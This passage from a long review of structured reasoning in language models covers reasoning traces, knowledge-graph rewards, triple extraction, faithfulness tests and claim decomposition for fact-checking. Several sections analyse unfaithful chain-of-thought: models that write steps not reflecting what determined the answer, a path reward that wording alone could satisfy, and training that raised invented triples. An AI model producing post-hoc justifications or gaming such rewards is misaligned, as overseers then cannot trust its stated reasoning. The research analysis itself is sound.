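Short conclusions could also save memory, since a program can delete each attempt once the model has written its conclusion. Sarwar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron-8B a second time for this, preventing later tokens from attending to a finished attempt. They estimated that deleting the attempts reduced the context used for reasoning by about 85%.

Average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 67.2%, a relative loss of 8.76%. This is lower than the 71.0% the same model scored after training on ordinary traces. The model solved 14 AIME24 questions instead of 19, and its GSM8K score fell from 91.3% to 86.0%, or about 70 fewer correct answers. Sarwar and colleagues blame cuts in the middle of a step and conclusions that missed the result. Their deletion software is also slow, so the method doesn't yet save time.

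Keeping only the words of the conclusions may hurt performance more than it appears to. The model could still attend to an attempt while it wrote the conclusion, so the internal vectors it stored for those tokens can hold information that the words don't. Researchers could measure this effect by having the model reprocess the conclusions as new text, without the attempts.

### A tag on every sentence

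Dong and Fan tried a lighter structure, in which each sentence of the reasoning begins with one of 23 tags, such as "decompose" or "verify". They had DeepSeek-R1 write tagged and untagged solutions to the same 500 hard problems, then fine-tuned a copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on tagged solutions did better on all six benchmarks in their main comparison, averaging 45.8% against 44.0% for the other. The original model averaged 44.6%, so training on untagged solutions slightly lowered its score.

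Tags also shorten the reasoning. When Dong and Fan prompted DeepSeek-R1 to use them on MATH-500, its average reasoning fell from 2,945 tokens to 1,577 at the same accuracy, so the tagged training traces were probably shorter too. The small model trained on them wrote shorter replies, and fewer of them hit the 8,000-token limit (apparently 10%, against 17%). A reply cut off at the limit usually has no answer, so shorter replies could explain much of the 1.8-point gain.

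### Right and wrong traces

If a model learns how to reason from the traces it is trained on, training it on incorrect traces should make it reason worse. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* with questions that take two simple steps to answer. One question asks who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace gives the relation between the two periods ("during") and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect trace gives a different relation and quotes an irrelevant job. Both traces end with the correct answer.

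They fine-tuned small models on answers alone, on answers with correct traces, and on answers with incorrect traces. CoTempQA contains questions about overlapping periods like the one above, MARCO contains questions from Bing search users, and bAbI consists of short artificial stories.

| Dataset and model (answer accuracy, %) | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTempQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
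| CoTempQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTempQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, and in three the model did best with no traces. Only Qwen on MARCO gained much from either kind of trace. Without traces, Qwen scored 3.4% on MARCO, which is so low that it may have failed to answer in the expected format.

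Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learn the layout of a trace and ignore its meaning. On CoTempQA, the traces may also affect where a model gets its answer. A model trained on incorrect traces can learn to ignore the fact it quotes and find the answer in the passage, while a model trained on correct traces can learn to copy the answer from the quoted fact. Qwen quoted the right fact only 79% of the time, so copying from a wrong fact would carry the mistake into its answer.

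The accuracy scores in the table are better evidence than the results about the traces themselves, some of which are hard to interpret. On MARCO, Qwen quoted the right passage more often after training on wrong passages (52.5%) than after training on right ones (40.6%), so the wrong traces may have contained useful evidence or the scoring may have been lenient. The paper's headline figure is that correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems, but some of the breakdowns behind such figures are inconsistent. Llama-3.2-1B is reported to have given a correct trace and a wrong answer in up to 94.76% of MARCO samples, although it got only 66.3% of the answers wrong.

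Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace for CoTempQA questions, with 25 rating each kind. DeepSeek-R1's long traces averaged 3.4 out of 5 for how easy they were to follow and understand, and the short correct traces averaged 4.8. The raters also found the long traces much more demanding (4.6 against 2.5). Yet for every model except Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning on the long traces produced the most accurate answers, and fine-tuning on the short correct ones produced the least accurate. People and models may well benefit from different traces, but length could explain both results, because a long trace is tiring to read but gives a model far more tokens in which to compare dates.

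### When the layout is enough

A language model can learn more from another model's reasoning traces than from human-written solutions, even when the traces end in the wrong answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B solve problems from MATH and separated its correct and incorrect solutions. Gemma-2-2B learned more from either set than from correct human-written solutions. With the larger model's traces, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B both reached 23% on MATH-500, compared with 17% and 19% after training on human solutions. They had also scored 17% and 19% before fine-tuning, with four worked examples in the prompt.

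Chandra and colleagues think that model-written text is easier to learn from because it resembles what the small model would write. Consistent with this, having a language model paraphrase the human solutions improved results. They also note that a solution with a wrong answer can contain many valid steps. Correctness still mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number from a few given ones. Three models scored 16% to 21% after training on solutions with wrong answers and 34% to 38% after training on those with right answers.

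Reinforcement learning can recover accuracy lost to fine-tuning on corrupted reasoning traces. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put errors into GSM8K traces, such as a wrong operator or an invented number, and carried each error through to the end. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of the data and counted a question as solved if at least one of two replies was right. After fine-tuning alone, the average score was 43.6% with clean traces and 13.8% when every trace was corrupt. After reinforcement learning (GRPO with answer rewards), it was about 60% at every level of corruption.

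They then replaced the GSM8K traces with tiny ones, of which a typical wrong example states that the sum of 655 and 115 is 26:

| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Final score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| 6,913 correct GSM8K traces | 60.7 |
| Eight correct three-line sums | 60.9 |
| Eight wrong three-line sums | 69.3 |

Examples with wrong sums can't teach arithmetic, so they must have helped in some other way. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. The scoring supports the claim about form, because it required the answer in an exact position after a marker, and the model without fine-tuning produced badly formatted traces. With 32 tries, that model solved 80.1% of the questions, less than ten percentage points behind the others.

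The advantage of short sums over full traces is harder to explain. Eight examples also mean far less fine-tuning than 6,913, which may leave the model freer to explore afterwards, and Misra and colleagues didn't test eight full traces. It is also unclear why eight wrong sums beat eight right ones by more than eight points, though some of that gap may reflect differences between training runs. However, every larger set of short sums, right or wrong, also beat all 361 versions of the full traces.

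Whether the content of a trace matters therefore seems to depend on the training that follows fine-tuning. Sarwar et al. and Bhambri et al. stopped after fine-tuning, so the differences they found between kinds of trace might shrink if they added answer rewards. But Misra et al. tested only one small model on easy maths problems, where the model often finds a right answer by chance and a program can recognise it.

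### Rewarding a path through a graph

An answer reward ignores how the model got there. A knowledge graph can supply a reward for the steps as well if the path that leads to the answer is known. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, generated multiple-choice medical questions from paths in a medical graph, so that each question came with its own chain of triples. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 19,660 of these questions and then used GRPO on 5,000 more. A right answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one −1, plus a reward for the reasoning:

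path reward = 1.2 × (share of the path's entity words that appear) + 0.3 if at least two appear

The maximum score is 1.5, before a penalty for repetition. The formula counts words and ignores relations, so for the *Salt Road* question, reasoning that mentions the film, Ana Petri and Lund would score the full 1.5 even if it denied that she was born there. The same reasoning with the wrong answer "Graz" would score 0.5. A reply that answered "Lund" without mentioning anything on the path would score only 0.1.

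These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on 3,675 test questions:

| Reward after fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.9 |
| Answer only (1 or 0) | 79.5 |
| Answer only (0.1 or −1) | 79.5 |
| Path only | 79.3 |
| Path and answer (1 or 0) | 68.0 |
| Path and answer (0.1 or −1) | 82.2 |

The best combination of rewards beat the answer reward alone by 2.7 points, or 98 questions, so the answer reward produced more than three-quarters of the total gain. Even the 2.7 points are doubtful. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the differences between rewards matter. A right answer is worth 1.0 more than a wrong one under one scheme and 1.1 more under the other. Such similar rewards should produce similar models, and they did without the path reward, but with it the scores differ by 14 points. Unless other settings also changed, single training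 runs must vary far too much to establish a gain of 2.7 points.

When the model was not fine-tuned first, adding the path reward to the answer reward lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points at all three training sizes. Kansal and Jha report that the 14-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions, but they did not train it with the answer reward alone. Its advantage could come from training on questions from the same graph as the test questions. One published reply to a five-step question gives the right answer, but its reasoning omits brain neoplasms and hydroxycarbamide, which are both on the path.

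Other systems balance rewards for answers and intermediate steps differently. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It caps the path reward at 0.8 and withholds it when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one by naming the right entities. *KG-Hopper* (2026) includes a reward for each query the model sends to the graph, which encourages it to look facts up but could also encourage pointless queries.

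### Learning which triples to write

In all of these methods, the graph or the traces are fixed before training starts. Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a single model both to write triples and to answer from them. In the first phase of their method, KBEVO, the model reads a passage and extracts triples. In the second, it answers the question without the passage. To look up a fact, it writes an entity and a relation, such as "Ana Petri" and "born in", and a program inserts the closest matching values from the stored triples.

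For each training question, the model writes four sets of triples and then eight answers from each set. Each answer's reward is its F1 score, and each set's reward is the average score of its eight answers, so nobody has to label the triples as good or bad. Suppose one set includes Petri's birthplace and six of its eight answers are right, while another leaves it out and only one answer is right, by luck. The sets' rewards are 0.75 and 0.125, so training favours the set with the birthplace.

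Noonan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without this step, the model soon stopped looking up facts and answered from memory. Brief fine-tuning prevented this, which fits the finding that small models need to learn the form of a solution before rewards can improve it.

### Triples against text under similar training

Search-R1, by Bowen Jin and colleagues, trains a model with the same kind of reward to search ordinary text. Noonan and colleagues retrained it on the same 7,000 HotpotQA questions as KBEVO, for the same 500 steps. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

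| Method (exact match, %) | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 32.4 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 63.1 | 30.6 |
| KBEVO, fine-tuning only | 35.6 | 16.7 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 36.8 |
| KBEVO | 46.1 | 26.4 | 51.4 | 62.5 | 46.6 |
| Search-R1 | 51.1 | 22.6 | 50.4 | 71.8 | 49.0 |

Text did better by 2.4 points on average. Triples were furthest behind on PopQA, where each question needs one fact, and the model couldn't answer from the triples if it hadn't extracted that fact. On MuSiQue, KBEVO led by 3.8 points (about 92 of 2,417 questions), and by 4.3 with Qwen3-1.7B. A search for a triple returns only a short value, so the model has less to read between steps. That may help most on MuSiQue, where plain RAG does very badly.

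KBEVO and Search-R1 had similar but not equal training. Only KBEVO had the examples from Gemini, while Search-R1 had one worked example in its prompt. KBEVO sampled 36 outputs per question and Search-R1 sampled five, although Noonan and colleagues point out that KBEVO's outputs are much shorter. The software cut the text Search-R1 retrieved to 1,024 characters per search. These differences mostly favour KBEVO, which makes Search-R1's higher average more convincing and KBEVO's lead on MuSiQue less convincing.

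A stored triple is easy to change, and Noonan and colleagues tested whether a model will use the new fact instead of what it remembers. They took 1,000 multi-step questions and replaced the facts behind 100 or 356 of them with false ones. KBEVO got clearly more of the expected answers than Search-R1 at both model sizes. But KBEVO searched the dataset's own labelled triples, which contain exactly the facts needed, while Search-R1 searched long passages containing the same facts, again cut to 1,024 characters. The test shows that the model can follow edited triples. Showing that triples are easier to edit or follow than text would require a test that gives Search-R1 the same facts as single sentences.

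### What the shared training changed

Noonan and colleagues also gave the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model triples from other extractors. On 1,000 questions from each of the three multi-hop sets, it averaged 35.6% with its own triples, 37.2% with Gemini's, and 24.6% with those from AutoSchemaKG, an extraction system that used Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the gap between its own triples and AutoSchemaKG's comes from unfamiliar wording, since training the model on AutoSchemaKG's triples from the start raised that score to 28.5%. Learning to extract and answer together therefore gave a small model triples nearly as useful as those of a much larger one.

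Triples that were more useful were not always more accurate. In an analysis of earlier versions of the model, reinforcement learning raised the number of triples the 4-billion-parameter model wrote per question from 166 to 299. The share that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged to be invented rose from 1.5% to 6.2%, or from two or three triples in a typical set to about 19.

The reward does little to prevent this, because the model looks up only about 5% of its triples. Noonan and colleagues tested whether the invented triples helped by deleting every triple that the judge considered unfaithful to the passage. Exact match on HotpotQA rose from 41.2% to 43.6%. The share of answers that relied on a search returning at least one invented triple rose from 9% before reinforcement learning to 42% after it. Of those answers after reinforcement learning, 30.5% were right, compared with 48.8% when every retrieved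 triple was faithful to the passage.

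## Using structured steps to check answers

Triples may be worth writing even when they don't change a model's accuracy, because a person or a program can check each one separately. If a model is asked where the director of *The Salt Road* was born and wrongly answers only "Graz", a reader has to research the whole question to find the mistake. If it also writes (The Salt Road, directed by, Ana Petri) and (Ana Petri, born in, Graz), the reader can look up each fact and replace the false one. This corrects the answer only if the model's answer depends on that triple.

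### Correct, readable and faithful steps

A step is correct if it is true and follows from what came before. It is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Suppose a model guesses "Lund" because many Swedish directors come from there, then writes two true triples to support the guess. Its steps are correct and readable but not faithful. If a model instead misreads the passage, writes (Ana Petri, born in, Graz) and answers "Graz" because of that triple, the step is faithful but false.

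Readability is the easiest of these to judge, but it is weak evidence about the other two. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns that well-documented medical reasoning may not have caused the answer. It describes a test by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed reasoning steps one at a time and counted a step as causal only if the model's prediction changed. Such a test can miss steps that matter. If two sentences name Ana Petri, deleting either one may not change the prediction, even though the model needs the name.

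### Sub-questions answered in separate contexts

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether decomposition makes reasoning more faithful by comparing ordinary chain-of-thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes sub-questions and their answers in a single reply. For example, one of their questions is whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon Great Dane, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, and the sub-questions could be how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is.

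In factored decomposition, the model writes the sub-questions itself and answers each one in a separate call that leaves out the original question. The incremental prompting that Madhwal and colleagues tested also used a separate call for each sub-question, but the model did not write the sub-questions.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets, including HotpotQA. They applied three main tests:

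- **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer is already settled after one step, the later steps probably didn't determine it.
- **Corruption.** They had the model put a mistake into one step, continue the reasoning from there and answer again.
- **A wrong suggestion.** They added a remark that the user thought a particular wrong option was correct. The model's reasoning never mentioned this remark, so if the answer changed, the reasoning had left out a cause.

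| Measure (%) | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by truncation, averaged over cut-off points | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corruption | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | 64.7 | 56.5 | 72.6 |

Factored decomposition made the model's answer depend more on the written steps than chain-of-thought did, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower, or about 50 of the 1,200 questions. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning, so factored decomposition, which uses separate contexts, kept only a third of chain-of-thought's gain over that score.

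Factored decomposition, however, was the most accurate method when the prompt contained a wrong suggestion. It helps by removing the misleading text, since the sub-questions usually don't contain the suggestion and the model answers them without seeing it. The sub-question format alone didn't help, since chain-of-thought decomposition lost 29.1 points, more than the 21.3 lost by ordinary chain-of-thought.

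The corruption results are harder to interpret. A paragraph of reasoning often contains several reasons for the same answer, so one false sentence may not change it, while an answer built from three sub-answers may depend on all of them. Decomposition could therefore score higher because it is less repetitive. The model was also able to answer most of the questions without any reasoning, so an unchanged answer may come from what it learned in training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record of the model's actual reasoning to compare with these measures, and that they tested only one model.

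Researchers have since run similar tests on reasoning models. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) cites Zidi Xiong and colleagues (2025), who edited the drafts that such models write before answering, and RFEval, a 2026 benchmark that alters their reasoning traces. Both concern free-form reasoning, so neither repeats the comparison with separate contexts. A reasoning model may also settle on "Lund" in its chain-of-thought before it writes any triples, much as the models in Amonkar and colleagues' tests often solved a puzzle before writing the program for it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which limits what written steps can show.

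### Does the answer follow an edit?

A doctor might correct one item in a model's checklist and expect the diagnosis to change. Somov and colleagues tested whether such edits change the model's answer, using tasks in which the structure completely determines the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is the sum of the items' weights. The researchers corrected a wrong item or reversed a right one, then had the model give the grade again.

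They tested 12 open models, with the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models switched off. These are averages over all 12:

| Task | Structure | Answer matches the model's own structure (%) | Answer also matches after an edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Marked rubric | 63 | 46 |
| Fact-checking claims | Answers to yes-or-no sub-questions | 70 | 46 |
| Checking statements against tables | Database query | 29 | 22 |
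| Predicting a program's output | Value of each variable at each step | 46 | 23 |

The largest drop was for Qwen3-235B on the programming task, from 74% to 16%. This model can often work out the output from the code itself, so it has little need for the list of values. Many of the edits made the list false, and ignoring a false list is sensible. But the models followed corrections even less reliably than they followed false edits. Some of that difference may arise because the researchers could make corrections only where a model had already made a mistake, probably on harder questions.

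Stronger instructions to trust the edited structure had mixed effects. The strongest version raised Qwen3-8B's score after edits from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that follow edits raised its grading score after edits to 73%. On fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the score after edits stayed at about 30%, so the model was no easier to correct.

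When the model passed its structure to a program that computed the answer, the gap between the two scores fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from models' difficulty computing the answer from the structure. But the program also stops a model from taking its answer directly from the question, so this test can't show which of the two caused the gap. Either way, someone who needs edits to take effect should let a program compute the answer.

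### Auditing the steps

A program can also check whether a model followed a required procedure. This is difficult with ordinary reasoning because models can express the same step in many ways, as *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) points out. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025), Leng, Cohen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write each step like a line of Python, with inputs, outputs and a name from a fixed list. No program runs these lines, so the inputs and outputs can be ordinary text.

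In one task, the model calculates a medical score from a patient's notes using a list of rules. If the first step lists six rules and only five later steps in the trace evaluate a rule, the model has skipped one. Leng and colleagues wrote such checks by hand after studying training examples. In a related task, the model applies a formula instead of rules.

| Check | Traces that failed (%) | Accuracy when failed (%) | Accuracy when passed (%) |
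|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: one evaluation step per rule | 14.0 | 21 | 47 |
| Rules: scores added correctly | 20.3 | 26 | 48 |
| Formulas: arithmetic exactly right | 49.0 | 84 | 83 |

A failed check was a useful warning of a wrong answer on the rule task, but not on the formula task, where the benchmark allows a tolerance that the check doesn't. More than half of the traces that passed the rule checks still ended in a wrong answer, so passing was only weak evidence that an answer was right. Longer lists of rules also give a model more chances to fail the check and to answer incorrectly, so part of the difference in accuracy between traces that passed and traces that failed may reflect harder questions.

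The model averaged 59.9% across all the benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for a model trained the same way on ordinary reasoning. The format therefore made checking possible without lowering average accuracy, though the effect varied by task.

Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that needs no handwritten checks. It uses a statistical model to learn which sequences of step names are common and flags unusual ones. On the rule task, accuracy was 32% for the least typical third of traces and 57% for the most typical third. When they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use the same format, the least typical traces were more accurate than the most typical, although that difference could be due to chance. Drawing more samples for the flagged traces didn't significantly improve accuracy over a single answer.

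*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) proposes checking the evidence for each step. The model writes single claims and cites a passage for each, and a separate verifier estimates whether the passage supports the claim. A program then blanks out the cited passage and repeats the check. If the verifier is just as confident that Ana Petri was born in Lund without the sentence about her birth, its confidence didn't depend on that citation. The program derives the final answer only from steps that passed verification. This tests whether the evidence supports a claim, but not whether the claim caused the model's original answer.

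### Abstaining when two answers disagree

Decomposition can flag doubtful answers even if nobody reads the steps. Madhwal and colleagues supplied GPT-5.1 with plans that barely changed its accuracy but gave it a second way to reach each answer. Under their rule, the system keeps the direct answer if the answer reached with the plan has the same meaning, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

On Bamboogle, 19 of GPT-5.1's 123 direct answers were wrong. The rule with the assistive plan rejected 14 answers, 12 wrong and two right. Accuracy was about 94% on the answers it kept, compared with 84.6% on all 123. It kept seven wrong answers because the second answer matched them.

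As an error detector, the rule therefore had a precision of 12/14 and a recall of 12/19, for an F1 of 73%. AUROC measures how well a method separates wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. One baseline prompts the model with "Are you sure?" and rejects the answer if the reply is no. The table also includes the F1 of a system that rejects every answer, which depends only on the share of wrong answers.

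| Model and questions | Direct answers wrong (%) | Reject everything (F1, %) | "Are you sure?" (F1, %) | Disagreement (F1, %) | Disagreement (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Bamboogle | 15 | 27 | 47 | 73 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.1, CRAG | 35 | 52 | 66 | 53 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 46 | 63 | 38 | 66 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | 55 | 71 | 51 | 92 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MuSiQue | 76 | 86 | 70 | 86 | 0.74 |
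| Qwen3-8B, MuSiQue | 88 | 94 | 79 | 91 | 0.65 |

Madhwal and colleagues report that rejecting answers when there was disagreement had a higher F1 than asking "Are you sure?" in 17 of 18 combinations of model and question set. But F1 is a poor measure when most answers are wrong. For Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, the disagreement rule scored 91%, while rejecting every answer would have scored 94%. The rule kept only about 36 of 282 answers, and roughly two-thirds of those were wrong.

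Disagreement can't catch a mistake the model makes both times. On CRAG, GPT-5.1 repeated so many mistakes that the disagreement rule caught only 40% of its errors. Asking "Are you sure?" did better there, and rejecting an answer when either method flagged it did best, with an F1 of 75%. Another baseline, a prompt that allowed "I don't know" and included examples of when to use it, also beat disagreement on CRAG, with an F1 of 60%.

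The rule's extra calls used more than four times as many tokens as "Are you sure?", so self-consistency, which used slightly more than the rule, is a more important comparison. Self-consistency caught very few errors when it rejected an answer only if fewer than four of seven samples agreed. Madhwal and colleagues then chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the test questions, which was six or seven matching answers. Averaged over three question sets, the disagreement rule still scored much higher for Llama 3.3 70B (89% against 67%), but sampling scored higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro (67% against 61%). Choosing the cut-off on the test questions favours sampling, but the result still casts doubt on whether the strongest models need a decomposed prompt to check answers. Rewording the question might expose some of the same errors with fewer tokens.

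### Splitting a text into claims

Many fact-checking systems split a finished text into small claims, check each against a reference and combine the results. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a minimal fact that a checker can verify without the surrounding text. The triple (Ana Petri, born in, Lund) meets this definition, but "She was born in Lund" doesn't because a checker can't tell who "she" is.

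*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) compared claims of different sizes. People labelled about 11,000 triples from 2,100 replies by seven models as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify from the reference. Seven automatic checkers then judged the same replies as a whole, by sentence, by short phrase and by triple. A reply was marked as contradicted if any part of it was contradicted.

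Checking by sentence raised F1 by about 5 points over checking whole replies, and checking by triple raised it by about 10. Checking by short phrase scored 3.5 points lower than checking by sentence, although phrases are smaller units. Hu and colleagues think this is because phrases overlap and have no clear boundaries, which makes them hard to extract well. The comparison may favour triples somewhat, because people assigned the reference labels to triples.

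A checker can easily miss one wrong date in a 150-token reply, so splitting the reply into small claims helps it find local errors. Checking more claims also creates more chances for false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of rejecting at least one claim in an accurate reply with 20 claims.

Extracting triples adds its own errors. In a human review of 30 replies, GPT-4's triples covered 92% of the facts, so 8% went unchecked. Mixtral's covered 86%, and 12% of its triples misrepresented the reply. A worked example in *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (2024) includes the triple (Paris, full, romantic), which no reference could confirm or refute.

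A missing date can also hide an error. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. If the extractor drops the date from a reply's claim that Trump was president in 2022, a checker may mark the triple as correct.

### When splitting helps a fact-checker

Results from other studies vary so much that Hu, Long and Wang (2025) called their paper *Decomposition Dilemmas*. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts raised the cost two to four times, but barely changed GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on specialised checkers. The paper recommends against splitting until it brings a clear gain in accuracy. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the best claim size depends on the checker, so splitting claims as finely as possible isn't always best.

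Splitting a claim seems most useful when the claim is only partly true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that systems often accepted a complex claim after finding evidence for only part of it. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a study of numerical claims, splitting helped most when the evidence conflicted. The paper attributes this to better retrieval, which was also the main benefit of sub-questions in Park and colleagues' experiments.

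How a system splits a text into claims can also change the text's score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) showed this for measures that report the share of supported claims. A reply with one false claim scores 75% if the system splits it into four claims and 90% if it splits it into ten. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences.

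Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether the benefit of splitting a claim into parts depends on which evidence accompanies each part. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims. People marked each sub-claim as true, false or unverified and highlighted the sentences that justified the label. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, then judged the rumours known to be true or false.

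| What the model received with the rumour | Without sub-claim labels (F1, %) | With correct sub-claim labels (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence, no sub-claims | 56.4 | not applicable |
| Sub-claims, each followed by all the evidence | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Sub-claims, each followed by its own evidence | 54.9 | 62.7 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when each sub-claim comes with its own evidence. But the 6.3-point gain also required the correct label for every sub-claim, which reveals much of the answer. With the same evidence but no labels, F1 was 1.5 points lower than without splitting, although balanced accuracy, which weights true and false rumours equally, was 1.5 points higher.

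On two other datasets without labels or matched evidence, splitting claims made no significant difference on one and lowered F1 from 75.5% to 68.8% on the other. Those prompts repeated all the evidence after every sub-claim, so the longer input may have caused some of the drop.

In a real system, a model has to predict the sub-claim labels. On a smaller test set, with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B, F1 was 59.6% when each sub-claim had its own evidence and 43.4% when the prompt repeated all the evidence. Akhter and colleagues argue that a labeller that often answers "unverified" does less damage than one that commits to wrong labels. Their results don't clearly support this, because a second, more cautious labeller led to nearly the same scores, 58.4% and 44.2%. For both labellers, people had chosen the matching evidence, which an automatic system would have to find itself to get the same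 benefit.
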